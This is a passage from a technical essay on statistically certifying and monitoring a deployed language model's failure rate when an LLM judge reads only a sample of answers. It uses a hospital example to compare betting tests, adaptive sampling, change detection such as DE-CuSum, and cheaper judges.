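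The delay also depends on how the operator adapts Khosravi and Huo's rule to sampling. Suppose π = 0.1. If the operator applies the rule to the ordinary increments of the judged outputs, the bet on each one is still 0.033 and the delay grows exactly tenfold. If the operator applies it to the weighted increments, λ settles near 0.033, because weighting doesn't change the average. The effective bet λ/π is then 0.33, which is much closer to the best bet, and certification takes about 350 verdicts. The hospital would wait about 3,500 rounds, not much longer than the 3,040 it would wait with every answer judged. Sampling adds so little delay here only because it happens to correct a bet that was too small. A hospital that judged every answer could also bet 0.33, and would certify after about 350 rounds.

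### Rates that change over time

If the verification rate varies, the theorem's bound grows by a factor of at most 1/π_min, where π_min is the lowest rate the operator ever uses. If the hospital alternates between rates of 0.05 and 0.35 from one answer to the next, it judges 20% of answers on average, but the factor is 20, the same as if it judged only 5%.

The delay grows only fivefold if the player adjusts λ to the current rate to keep the effective bet λ/π at 0.63. The judged outputs then form the same game as before, and the hospital needs 247 verdicts on average. Each pair of rounds yields an average of 0.4 verdicts, so certification takes about 1,230 rounds. In general, the rates used up to certification add up to 247 on average.

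The factor of 20 in the proof comes from using the lowest rate twice. The proof fixes the bet at π_min × margin/2 throughout, and it assumes that every round is as volatile as a round at the lowest rate. If the bet is half the margin times the current rate, the same steps give a bound that depends on the average rate. For the hospital, that bound is about 88,800 rounds instead of 355,200.

The fivefold figure also depends on a cap that follows the current rate. Under Khosravi and Huo's stricter cap, certification takes about 12 times as long as with full verification, even with the best bets. Xu and colleagues avoid relying on a single lowest rate by setting a separate floor for each round.

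The average rate is a good guide to the delay only if the hospital switches between rates quickly compared with the delay. If it spent its first 10,000 rounds at 0.05, it would usually certify during that stretch, before a higher rate could help, and the delay would be nearly 20 times as long as under full verification.

### Why no blind coin is faster

Agrawal and colleagues prove a minimum for any kind of test, including betting, when outputs are independent and the failure rate is constant. A test that is sure to certify a safe threshold eventually, and that certifies an unsafe one with probability at most δ, needs on average at least log(1/δ)/KL observations. For the hospital this is 247 verdicts, which is also the best that betting can do. Khosravi and Huo's lower figure of 218 applies to tests that may fail to certify a safe threshold 5% of the time.

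The result extends to a blind coin, which the operator tosses without regard to the output. In each round the hospital now observes a verdict with probability π and otherwise observes nothing. A round without a verdict is equally likely whether the failure rate is 2% or 5%, so it gives no evidence about which rate is correct. The KL divergence per round is therefore π times the divergence per verdict, or 0.001214 at π = 0.1, and every valid test needs at least 2,467 rounds on average. The betting game needs at most about 2,493, so a better analysis of the same sample could shorten the hospital's wait by at most about 1%.

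The hospital also can't reduce the number of verdicts it needs by changing the rate as it goes, for example by judging more answers when its wealth is close to the target. Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier's *On the Complexity of Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (2014) proves an inequality that counts observations instead of rounds and holds even when each decision to observe depends on everything seen so far. It gives the hospital the same minimum of 247 verdicts for any schedule of blind coins, so a schedule can only change how soon those verdicts arrive.

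*Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility* (2025) restates the inequality for a decision-maker who can choose among several kinds of measurement. The expected count of each kind is multiplied by its KL divergence, and the sum of these products must reach the minimum. A coin flip selects outputs without regard to their content, so it samples them in whatever proportions they arrive. An operator who could predict which verdicts would be most informative might reach the same total with fewer verdicts.

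## The case for choosing which outputs to judge

A blind coin gives each of the hospital's routine answers the same chance of being judged as each difficult one. Suppose again that 80% of answers are routine and fail 0.5% of the time, while 20% are difficult and fail 8% of the time. Out of 1,000 verdicts, about 800 are on routine answers, and only about four of those are fails, so the hospital could have guessed nearly all of them. Xu and colleagues prefer to use the judge on outputs whose verdicts do most to raise the player's wealth.

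The certificate stays valid when the rate depends on the output, provided that the weights match the rates and no rate is zero. The case for choosing outputs instead of flipping a blind coin therefore depends on how much sooner the hospital would get its certificate if it still judged 10% of its answers on average but chose them well.

### Where a judge call does most good

In Xu and colleagues' version of the betting game, the return on each round is α − (B/π) × failure, where π is now the judging rate for that output. The average rate must stay within the operator's budget. The bet λ must not exceed 1/(1/π_min − α), because a larger bet could leave the player in debt after a judged failure at the lowest rate. The largest bet is about 0.1 if the lowest rate is 10%, and about 0.01 if it is 1%.

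Maximising the growth of wealth directly is difficult, so Xu and colleagues maximise a lower bound on it:

λ × margin − λ² × (average squared return).

Khosravi and Huo's proof uses a bound of the same form, in which the rates affect only the last term. If a group makes up a share w of outputs and its verdicts have a standard deviation of σ, judging it at rate π contributes wσ²/π to the average squared return. One more call in that group lowers the contribution by an amount proportional to σ²/π². When this reduction is the same in every group, the operator gains nothing by moving calls between groups. This happens when each group's rate is proportional to its standard deviation.

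A verdict that fails with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). That is 0.071 for the routine answers and 0.271 for the difficult ones, so the difficult answers warrant about four times the sampling rate, even though they fail 16 times as often. For failure probabilities between 20% and 80%, the standard deviation stays between 0.4 and 0.5. The rule therefore has little effect unless the operator can identify outputs that almost certainly pass or almost certainly fail.

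The policy also relies on a forecast of each verdict. Xu and colleagues replace the weighted failure with

forecast + (B/π) × (failure − forecast),

which has the right average however poor the forecast is. The best forecast is the output's true probability of failure. The model under test can often supply an estimate of it, and a later section takes up the use of a cheap second judge for the purpose. Bad forecasts and badly chosen rates slow the certificate down but cannot make it invalid. Xu and colleagues bound the loss of growth, measured on their lower bound, by the average error in the rates, the average squared error in the forecasts and a term for imperfect betting.

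### Two ways to weight a verdict

Xu and colleagues weight only the failure, while Khosravi and Huo weight the whole increment. Xu and colleagues' method takes longer to certify, even when outputs are picked for judging at random, without regard to their content.

If the judge runs at a constant rate π, the wealth in Khosravi and Huo's method grows each round by at most π times KL(p‖α), the divergence per verdict, where p is the true failure rate. For the hospital, this limit is 0.001214 per round.

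In Xu and colleagues' version, a pass and an unread output raise wealth by the same factor. The player is in effect watching for a single event, a judged failure, which has probability πp in each round and would have probability πα if the threshold were exactly at the limit. The best growth is therefore KL(πp‖πα). For the hospital,

0.002 × log(0.002/0.005) + 0.998 × log(0.998/0.995) = 0.001172.

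Dividing log(1/δ) = 3.00 by each growth rate gives about 2,470 rounds if the player weights the whole increment and about 2,560, or 4% more, if they weight only the failure.

The gap widens when the budget is large. With α = 0.4 and a true failure rate of 0.3, the growth rates at π = 0.1 are 0.1 × KL(0.3‖0.4) = 0.00216 and KL(0.03‖0.04) = 0.00142. The delays are about 1,390 and 2,110 rounds, so the second is 52% longer.

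Treating a pass and an unread output alike discards the evidence in the passes. This loses little when the limit on the failure rate is 5%, because a pass is only 1.03 times as likely at a 2% failure rate as at 5%. The loss is larger with a 40% limit, where a pass is 1.17 times as likely at the true rate as at the limit and passes make up most of the verdicts. Merging two kinds of observation never adds evidence, so at a constant rate Khosravi and Huo's weighting is at least as fast as merging them, provided the player bets well.

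Xu and colleagues' method also limits failures as a share of all outputs, rather than as a share of released outputs. An operator can fix this by setting the whole return to zero for outputs the threshold would withhold, as Khosravi and Huo do.

### The hospital's two kinds of answer

Suppose the hospital weights the whole increment and sets its rates by Xu and colleagues' reasoning. The average squared increment is 0.0070 for routine answers and 0.0745 for difficult ones. The square roots are 0.084 and 0.273, and scaling them to an average of 10% gives rates of 6.9% for routine answers and 22.5% for difficult ones.

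The table compares these rates with three alternatives. All four designs use about the same number of judge calls per round, and each uses its own best constant bet. The middle columns show the player's remaining wealth after one judged failure.

| Rate for routine / difficult answers | Wealth left after a routine fail | Wealth left after a difficult fail | Expected rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 10% | 40% | 40% | 2,470 |
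| 6.9% / 22.5% | 14% | 74% | 2,210 |
| 8.5% / 16% | 19% | 57% | 2,030 |
| 3% / 38% | 12% | 93% | 4,650 |

Judging rates of 6.9% and 22.5% shorten the wait by about 10%. A calculation based only on the average squared increment gives a 28% reduction, to about 1,780 rounds. That estimate is too high because the bound that Xu and colleagues maximise is accurate for small bets, and the hospital's best bets are larger than that.

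Failures among the routine answers are rare, but they limit the bet. Routine answers are judged at a rate of 6.9%, so each judged failure counts about 14.5 times, and the player has to keep the bet low enough to survive it. Judging the difficult answers more often makes their failures much less damaging, which would justify a larger bet if not for the routine failures. The best λ is therefore 0.062, slightly below the 0.063 that suits the blind coin.

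Milder rates work better. At 8.5% and 16%, which is close to the best split, the player can raise λ to 0.073 and certify after about 2,030 rounds, 18% sooner than with the blind coin. With more uneven rates of 3% and 38%, the hospital would wait nearly twice as long as if it had ignored the difference between the groups.

Wealth cannot grow faster per round than the bet times the margin, and the bet cannot exceed π_min/(1 − α). A hospital that judges any group's outputs at a rate below about 3.8% will therefore wait longer for certification than if it judged a random 10% of all outputs, whatever rates it uses for the other groups. The only exception would be a group known never to fail.

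Low floors cause similar trouble in other methods. The scheme in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) adjusts its acceptance and rejection thresholds only when it consults an expensive oracle, and divides each adjustment by the probability of that consultation. Its error bound depends on 1 + 2η/q_min, where η is the step size and q_min is the floor on the consultation probability. When the floor is small, halving it nearly doubles this quantity.

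Forecasts shorten the delay only slightly in this example. Suppose the hospital weights only the failure, judges each answer with the same 10% probability, and forecasts a failure rate of 0.5% for every routine answer and 8% for every difficult one. These forecasts match the groups' exact failure rates, but they reduce the delay only from 2,560 to about 2,380 rounds because they give little indication of which answers within a group will fail.

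### When choosing pays more

Choosing which outputs to judge helps more when the failure rate is close to the budget, which is also when certification is slowest. If routine answers fail 1% of the time and difficult ones 16%, the overall rate is 4%, and judging every output with the same 10% probability takes about 26,600 rounds to certify. The same square-root rule sets the judging rates at 6.6% for routine answers and 23.6% for difficult ones, which cuts the delay by 28%, to about 19,200 rounds. With such a thin margin the player has to bet cautiously anyway, so the heavy weights on routine failures no longer limit the bet much.

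Choosing which outputs to judge also helps when nearly all failures come from a small group that the operator can recognise. Suppose that 90% of answers are routine and fail once in 10,000 times, while the other 10% fail 20% of the time. Judging a random 10% of all answers takes about 2,490 rounds to reach certification. Judging 8% of the routine answers and 28% of the others takes about 1,430, or 42% fewer. But with the best bet in this case, one judged failure among the routine answers leaves the player with less than 1% of their wealth. A hospital would have to be very sure of the one-in-10,000 rate before betting so heavily, and it probably couldn't be without thousands of verdicts.

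Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, reach a similar condition for a related problem. They estimate an average rating by combining a cheap rater that scores every input with an expensive rater that scores a random selection. Their best input-dependent rate for using the expensive rater is proportional to the square root of the cheap rater's expected squared error on that input, up to a cut-off above which the expensive rater always scores the input. This rule reduces to a constant rate if the expected squared error is the same for every input. It improves on a constant rate when the errors vary strongly between inputs, for instance because some prompts are much harder than others.

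### How much of the saving comes from choosing

Xu and colleagues tested their method with a 10% limit on the failure rate, an error level of 5% and an average labelling rate of 30%. In a simulation, each item had a known probability of being positive, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each of 100 trials ended after 2,500 labels. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, each trial ended after 3,000 labels. They compared two input-dependent policies with labelling everything and with labelling at random regardless of input. One policy took its uncertainty estimates from a pretrained model, and the other updated such estimates as labels came in.

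At every number of labels, both policies got closer to the best safe setting than the blind coin did, and every method kept its rate of unsafe settings below 5%. Xu and colleagues report the comparison as curves and don't say how many labels were saved. More importantly, the two policies also used forecasts, while the paper describes the blind coin only as a way of picking which outputs to label, so the advantage could come from better choices, from the forecasts or from both.

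Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, start from a scheme by Zrnic and Candès that estimates an average by combining a model's predictions with a limited number of true labels. The probability of labelling an item is a mixture of a constant and a term that rises with the model's uncertainty about that item. Zrnic and Candès weight the two equally. Sfyraki and Wang varied the weights and kept the predictions. When they put all the weight on the constant, so that uncertainty no longer affected which items were labelled, the confidence intervals were about as narrow as before and often slightly narrower.

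This finding comes from tests on a post-election survey, politeness ratings, wine reviews and a synthetic dataset. The main comparison used labelling budgets between 15% and 40% over 50 trials. A rule that ignores the current item matched the half-and-half mixture on all four datasets and did marginally better on two.

Their theory covers only the case where the rate may depend on past items but not on the current one. The best policy is then to label at the highest constant rate the budget allows, which agrees with the earlier result that no schedule of blind coins reduces the number of verdicts needed. The theory doesn't rule out a gain from looking at the current item, so the evidence against such a gain comes from the four datasets. None of them involves rare failures, where standard deviations can differ most. The intervals also measure the precision of an average, not the time needed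 to certify a limit.

In *CELEUS* (2026), Zhou, Ye and colleagues report much larger savings in evaluating language models. Their method, also called CELEUS, estimates a model's error rate on a fixed pool of test items and maintains an anytime-valid confidence interval for it. The evaluation stops once the interval is no wider than 5 percentage points.

CELEUS gives every item a surrogate score, which stands in for the true result until the item is evaluated. In the main experiments, the score measures how widely the model under test spreads its probability over the possible answers. A second, smaller model helps to pick which items to evaluate. CELEUS records 1 where the two models give different answers and 0 where they agree. It distributes 60% of the selection probability in proportion to the gap between this number and the surrogate score, and spreads the other 40% evenly over the remaining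 pool. Once an item's true result is in, CELEUS divides the surrogate's error on it by the probability of having picked it.

Ideally, the probability of selecting an output would be proportional to the size of the surrogate's error on it, subject to the floor. That error is unknown until the output is judged, so the disagreement between models serves as a guess.

The next table gives the median number of evaluated items that each method needed. The first row is the standard betting interval of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas with uniform sampling. The second is a version of CELEUS that also samples uniformly and has no surrogate.

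| Method | SST-2 (film-review sentiment) | MMLU (exam questions) | AG News (news topics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard betting interval | 6,889 | 8,144 | 15,336 |
| CELEUS, uniform and without surrogate | 3,844 | 5,110 | 8,298 |
| Full CELEUS | 3,156 | 3,242 | 5,840 |

Full CELEUS needs 54% to 62% fewer evaluations than the standard method. But 62% to 82% of that saving already appears in the second row, where the choice of items is unguided. The full method improves on that row by 18%, 37% and 30%, though these gains reflect both the surrogate and the choice of items. With the surrogate held fixed, guided selection lowered the variance of each round's estimate by 27% on SST-2, 20% on MMLU and 5% on AG News.

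A further experiment in *CELEUS* used surrogates of known quality to vary the selection method and the surrogate's quality separately. Replacing uniform selection with selection based on the surrogate's true errors cut the number of evaluations by 20% to 67%, depending on the dataset and the surrogate. Operators don't have access to those true errors, so this is the most that kind of selection could save. Improving the surrogate from worthless to good cut the number by 45% to 84%. In most of these comparisons, improving the surrogate helped more than improving selection, although better selection helped a great deal when the surrogate was poor.

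The test nearest to the hospital's problem measured the toxicity of a model's continuations of 99,442 prompts, with an average score of 4.7%. CELEUS needed a median of 529 evaluations, 29% fewer than the standard method's 746. Zhou and colleagues had tried five floors on the same pool and used the one that worked best, so the 29% figure is probably somewhat too high. The best floor was the highest they tried, with 80% of the selection probability spread evenly. On the classification tasks, the best floors were mostly between 30% and 50%, and very low floors slowed the method down because they allow large weights, as in the hospital's example.

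A hospital could not copy CELEUS directly, because CELEUS chooses each item from a pool, while the hospital must take questions as patients and doctors ask them and can only adjust the probability that each output is judged. CELEUS also needs the second model's answer for every item in the pool. Its own bookkeeping takes little computation by comparison. If all model outputs are computed beforehand, CELEUS saves time overall once each evaluation takes more than about 1 to 3 milliseconds, and an LLM judge takes seconds.

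Zhou and colleagues also show that a confidence interval can be unreliable when the analysis doesn't match how the items were chosen. An earlier method, Cer-Eval, sorts the pool into groups using the results so far, then reuses those results to compute its confidence interval. In a synthetic test with a 5% error level, Cer-Eval's final interval missed the true value 16.1% of the time, compared with 2.1% for CELEUS.

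The hospital would also have to find out which answers are difficult. It needs about 250 verdicts to certify its threshold, and only about five will be fails, which is far too few to learn a good policy from. But it already has a confidence score for every answer. On ImageNet, Xu and colleagues' fixed policy, based on a pretrained model's probabilities, did about as well as the one that kept learning, so an existing score may be enough.

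Moderate rates also limit the added delay if the score turns out to be useless. Suppose the hospital judges 8.5% of supposedly routine answers and 16% of supposedly difficult ones, but both groups fail 2% of the time. It would then wait about 2,700 rounds instead of 2,470, or about 10% longer. By comparison, it would save 18% of the wait if the score were as informative as in the example.

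## The case for choosing when to judge

A hospital that cannot tell which answers most need a verdict can still choose when to judge. It could judge every answer while it knows little about the model, judge fewer once the record looks good, and return to judging every answer when something seems to have gone wrong. If this is right, a constant 10% rate judges more answers than needed while the model seems to be working well, and too few when the hospital knows little about the model or suspects a problem.

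### Dodge's plan for the production line

The idea goes back at least to 1943, when Harold Dodge of Bell Telephone Laboratories published a continuous sampling plan for goods coming off a production line. Inspectors start by checking every item. After a set number of good items in a row, they check only a random fraction until they find a faulty one, then return to checking every item.

Suppose the required run is 50 items, the fraction is one in ten, and inspectors replace every faulty item they find with a good one. The long-run averages are then:

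| Fault rate of the line | Share of items inspected | Fault rate of shipped items |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 0.8% |
| 2% | 23% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 59% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 96% | 0.4% |

The amount of inspection adjusts to the line's quality without anyone knowing that quality beforehand. A bad line rarely produces 50 good items in a row, so inspectors check nearly everything and catch nearly every fault. If the line's fault rate is constant, then no more than about 2.2% of shipped items are faulty on average, whatever that rate is.

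This guarantee does not carry over to the hospital, which releases answers before it has the verdicts and so cannot replace those that fail. Dodge's limit is also a long-run average, while the hospital's contract applies at all times. Finally, a run of passes is weak evidence if one waits long enough for it, because even a model that fails 10% of the time produces 50 passes in a row after about 1,930 outputs on average.

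But the hospital can use a proper test, instead of a run of passes, to decide when to judge fewer answers. It would judge every answer until the player's wealth reaches its target, then drop to a rate such as 10%. The certificate stays valid because Khosravi and Huo's theorem lets the verification rate depend on anything in the past record, including the current wealth.

After certifying a threshold, the hospital has reason to keep judging a fraction of outputs because the failure rate may rise later. If the threshold were sure to stay safe, the hospital could stop judging unless it wanted to certify a more permissive threshold.

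### Noticing a rise

Statisticians call this problem change detection. Observations follow one pattern until some unknown moment and another pattern afterwards, and the aim is to detect the change soon after it happens, with few false alarms. A standard method is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum".

Suppose the hospital's model normally fails 2% of the time and the hospital wants to detect a rise to 8%. It keeps a running score, starting at zero. A fail is four times as likely at 8% as at 2%, so each fail adds log 4, or 1.386. A pass is slightly less likely at 8%, so each pass subtracts 0.063. Whenever the score falls below zero, the hospital resets it to zero, because a long good record could otherwise hide a later rise. The hospital raises the alarm when the score passes log 10,000, or 9.21, which keeps false alarms at least 10,000 answers apart on average.

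If the hospital judges every answer, the alarm comes about 170 answers after the rise. If it judges a random half, it needs the same number of verdicts, so it waits about 340 answers. At 10% it waits about 1,700.

Banerjee and Veeravalli (2014), in *Data-Efficient Minimax Quickest Change Detection with Composite Post-Change Distribution*, found the same doubling of the delay in simulations with normally distributed data. They skipped every other observation instead of skipping half at random, which has nearly the same effect. When they used the running score to choose which observations to skip, they still skipped half, but the delay grew only by a small constant.

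### How DE-CuSum decides what to skip

Their method builds on an algorithm called DE-CuSum ("data-efficient CUSUM"), which Banerjee and Veeravalli (2012), in *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings*, had introduced earlier. In the hospital's case, it works as follows:

1. While the score is at or above zero, judge the next answer and update the score as in CUSUM.
2. If the score falls below zero, don't reset it. Stop judging instead.
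3. For each answer that goes by unread, add a small fixed amount μ to the score. When the score would reach or pass zero, set it to exactly zero and start judging again.
4. Raise the alarm when the score passes the alarm level.

Suppose μ is 0.0038. A pass at a score of zero lowers the score to −0.063, so the hospital skips 17 answers and judges the eighteenth. It keeps judging one answer in 18 as long as the verdicts are passes. A fail raises the score to 1.386, and the hospital then judges every answer until the score falls below zero again, which takes 22 passes, or more if there are further fails. This is much like Dodge's plan, except that the amount of full judging depends on how much evidence of trouble there is. At a failure rate of 2%, the hospital judges about 10% of its answers overall.

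If the failure rate rises to 8%, the alarm comes after about 430 answers, compared with about 1,700 when judging at random with the same number of verdicts before the rise. Unread answers cannot cause false alarms, so either design could use a lower alarm level and still keep false alarms 10,000 answers apart. The delays would then be about 390 and 1,260 answers.

With DE-CuSum, the delay is about 260 answers longer than under full judging. Most of the extra delay is the wait for a first fail. At a failure rate of 8%, the hospital needs 12 or 13 verdicts on average to see one, which takes about 225 answers when it judges one answer in 18. Once the score is well above zero, the hospital judges every answer, so raising the alarm level adds no more to the delay than it would under full judging.

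Banerjee and Veeravalli prove in general that the delay of DE-CuSum exceeds that of CUSUM by at most a constant that does not depend on the alarm level. The constant grows as μ shrinks, so skipping more observations still adds delay. In their simulations, skipping half of the observations before the change added little delay, and skipping three quarters added about six time steps. In *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) report a similar result for a related algorithm that assumes some prior knowledge of when the change will come. At moderate false-alarm rates, it skipped more than half of the observations and its delay was within 10% of the delay with no skipping.

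The limit on observations applies only before the change, so after a rise the hospital may judge nearly every answer until the alarm, as it presumably would want to.

DE-CuSum requires the operator to know both the normal failure rate and the raised one. The 2014 method removes the second requirement by keeping two scores. One is designed for the change of interest that is hardest to detect, and it determines which observations to skip. The other allows for a change of any size and determines when to raise the alarm. The method works well only if the skipping score drifts upwards after any change that matters. A score designed for a rise to 8% drifts upwards at any failure rate above about 4.4%, so the hospital could use it to watch for any breach of its 5% budget.

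### Waiting for the next verdict

If the failure rate starts to rise just after the hospital has judged an answer, the rise goes unnoticed at least until the next verdict. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, asks whether a better rule for choosing when to judge could avoid this wait. The operator sees every input for free but pays for each label, here a verdict. The alarm should go off only if the failure rate exceeds a limit τ, however much the inputs change.

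Let b be the rate at which the operator requests labels under normal conditions, and let A set the strictness of false-alarm control, so that the chance of a false alarm within the first m rounds is at most m/A. Cao proves that, for any rule that times its requests using only past labels, the worst-case delay is at least about

log A / KL + 1/b,

where KL is the divergence between the new failure rate and τ. The first term is the time needed to gather evidence even with every label. The second is the wait for the next label. At a label rate of 1%, for example, it is about 100 rounds.

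This form of the result applies when b shrinks in proportion to 1/log A, which keeps the two terms similar in size. The wait becomes negligible beside the evidence term if b shrinks more slowly, and dominates if b shrinks faster. Banerjee and Veeravalli hold the fraction of observations fixed while making false alarms ever rarer, so in their analysis the wait is part of the constant. Whether any rule based on past labels can get as low as Cao's bound is an open question.

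At a 10% judging rate, 1/b is only ten answers, while DE-CuSum adds 260 in the hospital's example. The bound counts the wait for one label, but a single pass provides almost no information, so the hospital has to wait for a fail. The gap is similar in Cao's own simulations, where the failure rate rose from 7% to 14% against a limit of 10%. The controllers that used only past labels had an extra delay of 33 to 39 times 1/b.

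### Letting the inputs trigger the judge

Monitoring inputs, which requires no labels, can shorten the delay if whatever raises the failure rate also changes the inputs. Cao's trigger divides the stream into blocks and compares each block's average input with what is normal. If a block looks unusual, the operator requests every label in the next block. The trigger is set so that normal inputs set it off only a fraction b of the time. Only labels count as evidence for an alarm, so an unusual input cannot cause one by itself. In a model with normally distributed inputs and a harmful shift of fixed size, the trigger removes the 1/b term from the delay, leaving about log A / KL.

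Cao then tested the trigger on data from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs. Two models, one predicting income and the other travel time, were trained on Californian data and then given data from other states. With the trigger, the delay after a harmful shift hardly depended on the label budget. The best of three controllers that used only past labels took 3.4 to 19.5 times as long, even though Cao chose it after seeing the results.

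The trigger did badly when the failure rate rose and the inputs stayed the same. The table gives average delays in rounds, with runs that raised no alarm counted as 200,000 rounds:

| Task and label budget | Input trigger, harmful input shift | Input trigger, same inputs | Past labels only, same inputs | Both combined, same inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, 1% | 1,063–2,030 | 136,060 | 4,906 | 9,614 |
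| Income, 0.2% | 1,245–2,230 | 193,622 | 18,957 | 41,934 |
| Travel time, 1% | 838–1,029 | 191,466 | 11,052 | 18,634 |
| Travel time, 0.2% | 858–1,051 | 200,000 | 42,502 | 70,236 |

In the last row, the trigger alone missed the rise in all 500 runs. The combined rule splits the label budget between the trigger and a controller that uses past labels. It missed the rise in 49 of those runs and was slower than the controller alone. After harmful input shifts, however, it was about as fast as the trigger.

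The trigger stays within its label budget only while the inputs look normal, so even a harmless shift can make it request nearly every label. Inputs from Washington, DC and South Dakota differ from California's by a similar amount, but the income model's error rate rises from 17.1% to 27.8% in South Dakota and falls to 14.9% in Washington, DC. The trigger cannot distinguish these cases without labels, so it requested more than 99.7% of the labels after the shift to Washington, DC. It requested about 99.98% after a harmless shift to Alaska.

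A flu season could have the same effect at the hospital. The mix of questions would change, and the judge would read nearly every answer for weeks, even if the model answered them well. The hospital would need a spending limit, or a rule for accepting the new mix as normal once the judge has passed enough answers. Cao tried such a rule on the income task, and it reduced the labelling after the shift to Washington.

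Weekly retraining presents the opposite difficulty, since it can raise the failure rate while patients and doctors keep asking the same questions. Unlike Cao's monitor, the hospital knows when it retrains, so it can schedule extra judging after each update. It could also watch the model's confidence scores, which require no extra judging and may shift when the model changes.

### Before the first certificate

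These savings come from detecting a later rise and don't carry over to the first certificate. In change detection, the hospital starts by assuming the model is safe. The score keeps returning to zero during the quiet period, so verdicts from that period have little lasting effect and skipping most of them does little harm. In certification, the hospital doesn't assume the model is safe, and every pass adds to the player's wealth. If the hospital doesn't judge an answer, it has to get the missing evidence from another one.

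If the failure rate is constant, a verdict is as informative in the first week as in the tenth. At a 2% failure rate the hospital needs about 247 verdicts, and it can only choose when to collect them. If it judges every answer from the start, it gets its certificate after about 247 answers, instead of the 2,470 it would take if it judged a random tenth of them (π = 0.1). It makes the same number of judge calls up to that point either way, but judging everything lets it start releasing answers in about a tenth of the time.

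The hospital gets this benefit only if it caps its bets according to the current verification rate. Khosravi and Huo's cap depends on the lowest rate, so a hospital that plans to drop to 10% later could bet no more than about 0.105 from the first day, even while it judges every answer. The first certificate would then take about 990 verdicts, four times as many as with the best bet.

Full judging also needs a limit on the number of verdicts. If the model is unsafe, the player's wealth will probably never reach its target, and without a limit the hospital would pay for a verdict on every answer indefinitely. The test allows stopping at any time, so the hospital can give up after, for example, 580 verdicts. That limit would cut off only about one run in twenty if the model fails 2% of the time. A model that fails 4% of the time would usually hit the limit, which may be acceptable because its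 failure rate is so close to the budget.

It also matters which certificate ends the full judging. Khosravi and Huo's procedure tests 15 thresholds, and the first to pass may be a strict one that withholds most answers. If the hospital drops to judging 10% of answers at that point, gathering the remaining evidence for each more permissive threshold takes ten times as many rounds. It would often be better to keep judging every answer until a threshold with an acceptable release rate passes.

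None of this works if the judge is too slow to read every answer as it arrives. The hospital could still do the early judging before deployment, on questions it already has. Khosravi and Huo similarly start their e-processes with verdicts from a calibration phase. The hospital would then have to assume that a threshold that was safe on the old questions is also safe on the new ones.

### Restarts at a low rate

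Model drift can force the hospital to restart certification. Khosravi and Huo's guarantee holds only if a certified threshold stays safe, and their own data suggest it may not. In one live experiment, a mathematics model produced eight batches of 100 answers and learned from the correct ones after each batch. The estimated highest safe threshold fell three times. Some of those drops may be noise because each batch was small. At π = 0.1, the judge would have given only about ten verdicts per batch, too few to tell noise from a real drop.

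Their remedy is to restart from scratch at preset times, and each restart uses up roughly 100 to 400 rounds. When the model drifts moderately, they advise leaving 1,000 to 2,000 rounds between restarts, an interval called an epoch. An operator who judges every output therefore loses 5% to 40% of each epoch to re-certification.

At π = 0.1, the same re-certification takes about 1,000 to 4,000 rounds. With epochs of 1,000 rounds, the operator would on average regain its certificate just as the next restart cancelled it, or not at all. With epochs of 2,000 rounds, it could release outputs at most about half the time. Khosravi and Huo recommend sampling for expensive judges and restarts for drifting models, but they don't work out what happens when an operator needs both. Such an operator needs epochs short enough to limit drift but long enough for a sampled judge to certify something.

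The restarting procedure also gives each later epoch a smaller share of δ. With δ = 0.10 and 15 thresholds, the player needs a wealth of about 250 in the first epoch and about 25,000 in the tenth. For a threshold that releases 60% of answers, of which 2% fail, even the best constant bet takes about 760 rounds of full judging in the first epoch and about 1,390 in the tenth. An epoch of 1,000 rounds would therefore soon be too short even if the judge read every answer, and the hospital's small budget makes certification slower still.

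As one response, the operator can judge every output after each restart and drop to 10% once it has re-certified. With Khosravi and Huo's figures, the average rate over an epoch is then between 15% and 46%, well above the 10% the operator intended.

Another option is to restart certification only when a monitor such as DE-CuSum raises an alarm. If the model is usually stable, the operator avoids most re-certifications. The evidence in each epoch remains valid because a new e-process can start at any time chosen using only past data. But the certificate doesn't cover outputs released between a rise in the failure rate and the alarm. If the hospital's failure rate jumped to 8% and the alarm took 430 answers, the hospital would release about 34 faulty answers in that period, where its budget allows about 21. Whether that breaches the contract depends on how many good answers it had released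 before.

Khosravi and Huo suggest an early restart when the accuracy of the confidence scores worsens by more than 20% for a sustained period. That check also relies on verdicts, and π = 0.1 provides only a tenth as many as judging every output would.

For models that change more aggressively, they advise epochs of 200 to 500 rounds. Re-certification could then take a whole epoch even if every output is judged, and the hospital, which needs at least 760 rounds, would never release anything. No schedule of judge calls can fix this, because the epoch doesn't contain enough outputs. The hospital would have to update its model less often or get more evidence from each answer.

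## The case for a cheaper judge on every output

If the hospital judges a random tenth of the answers, it has no verdict on the rest. For the same money, a smaller, cheaper judge might evaluate all of them. It would make more mistakes, but its verdicts on every answer can still be more useful than better verdicts on a few, provided the hospital knows how common the mistakes are. The hospital can then work out how often this judge would flag a model that fails exactly 5% of the time, and certify the model by testing its flag rate against that figure instead of 5%.

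Below, a "real" failure is an output that a trusted judge would fail. The trusted judge may be a person or the expensive LLM judge, and the cheap judge stands in for it.

### From a real budget to a judged budget

Two numbers describe the cheap judge's mistakes. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that it flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of good outputs that it flags wrongly. If the real failure rate is R, the cheap judge flags

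judged failure rate = TPR × R + FPR × (1 − R).

Suppose that the judge catches 90% of failures and raises false alarms on 3% of good outputs. Out of 10,000 releasable outputs, the expected numbers are:

| | Model at the 5% limit | Model that fails 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 500 | 200 |
| Real failures flagged | 450 | 180 |
| Good outputs flagged | 285 | 294 |
| All flags | 735 | 474 |

A real budget of 5% becomes a judged budget of 7.35%, and the hospital's model, which fails 2% of the time, has a judged failure rate of 4.74%. Most of the flags on this model are false alarms, but the test still works because the judged rate rises with the real rate whenever the TPR is above the FPR.

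The hospital can play the same betting game with 7.35% instead of 5%. The KL divergence between 4.74% and 7.35% is 0.00567 per verdict, so wealth reaches 20 after about 528 judged outputs, compared to 247 with a perfect judge.

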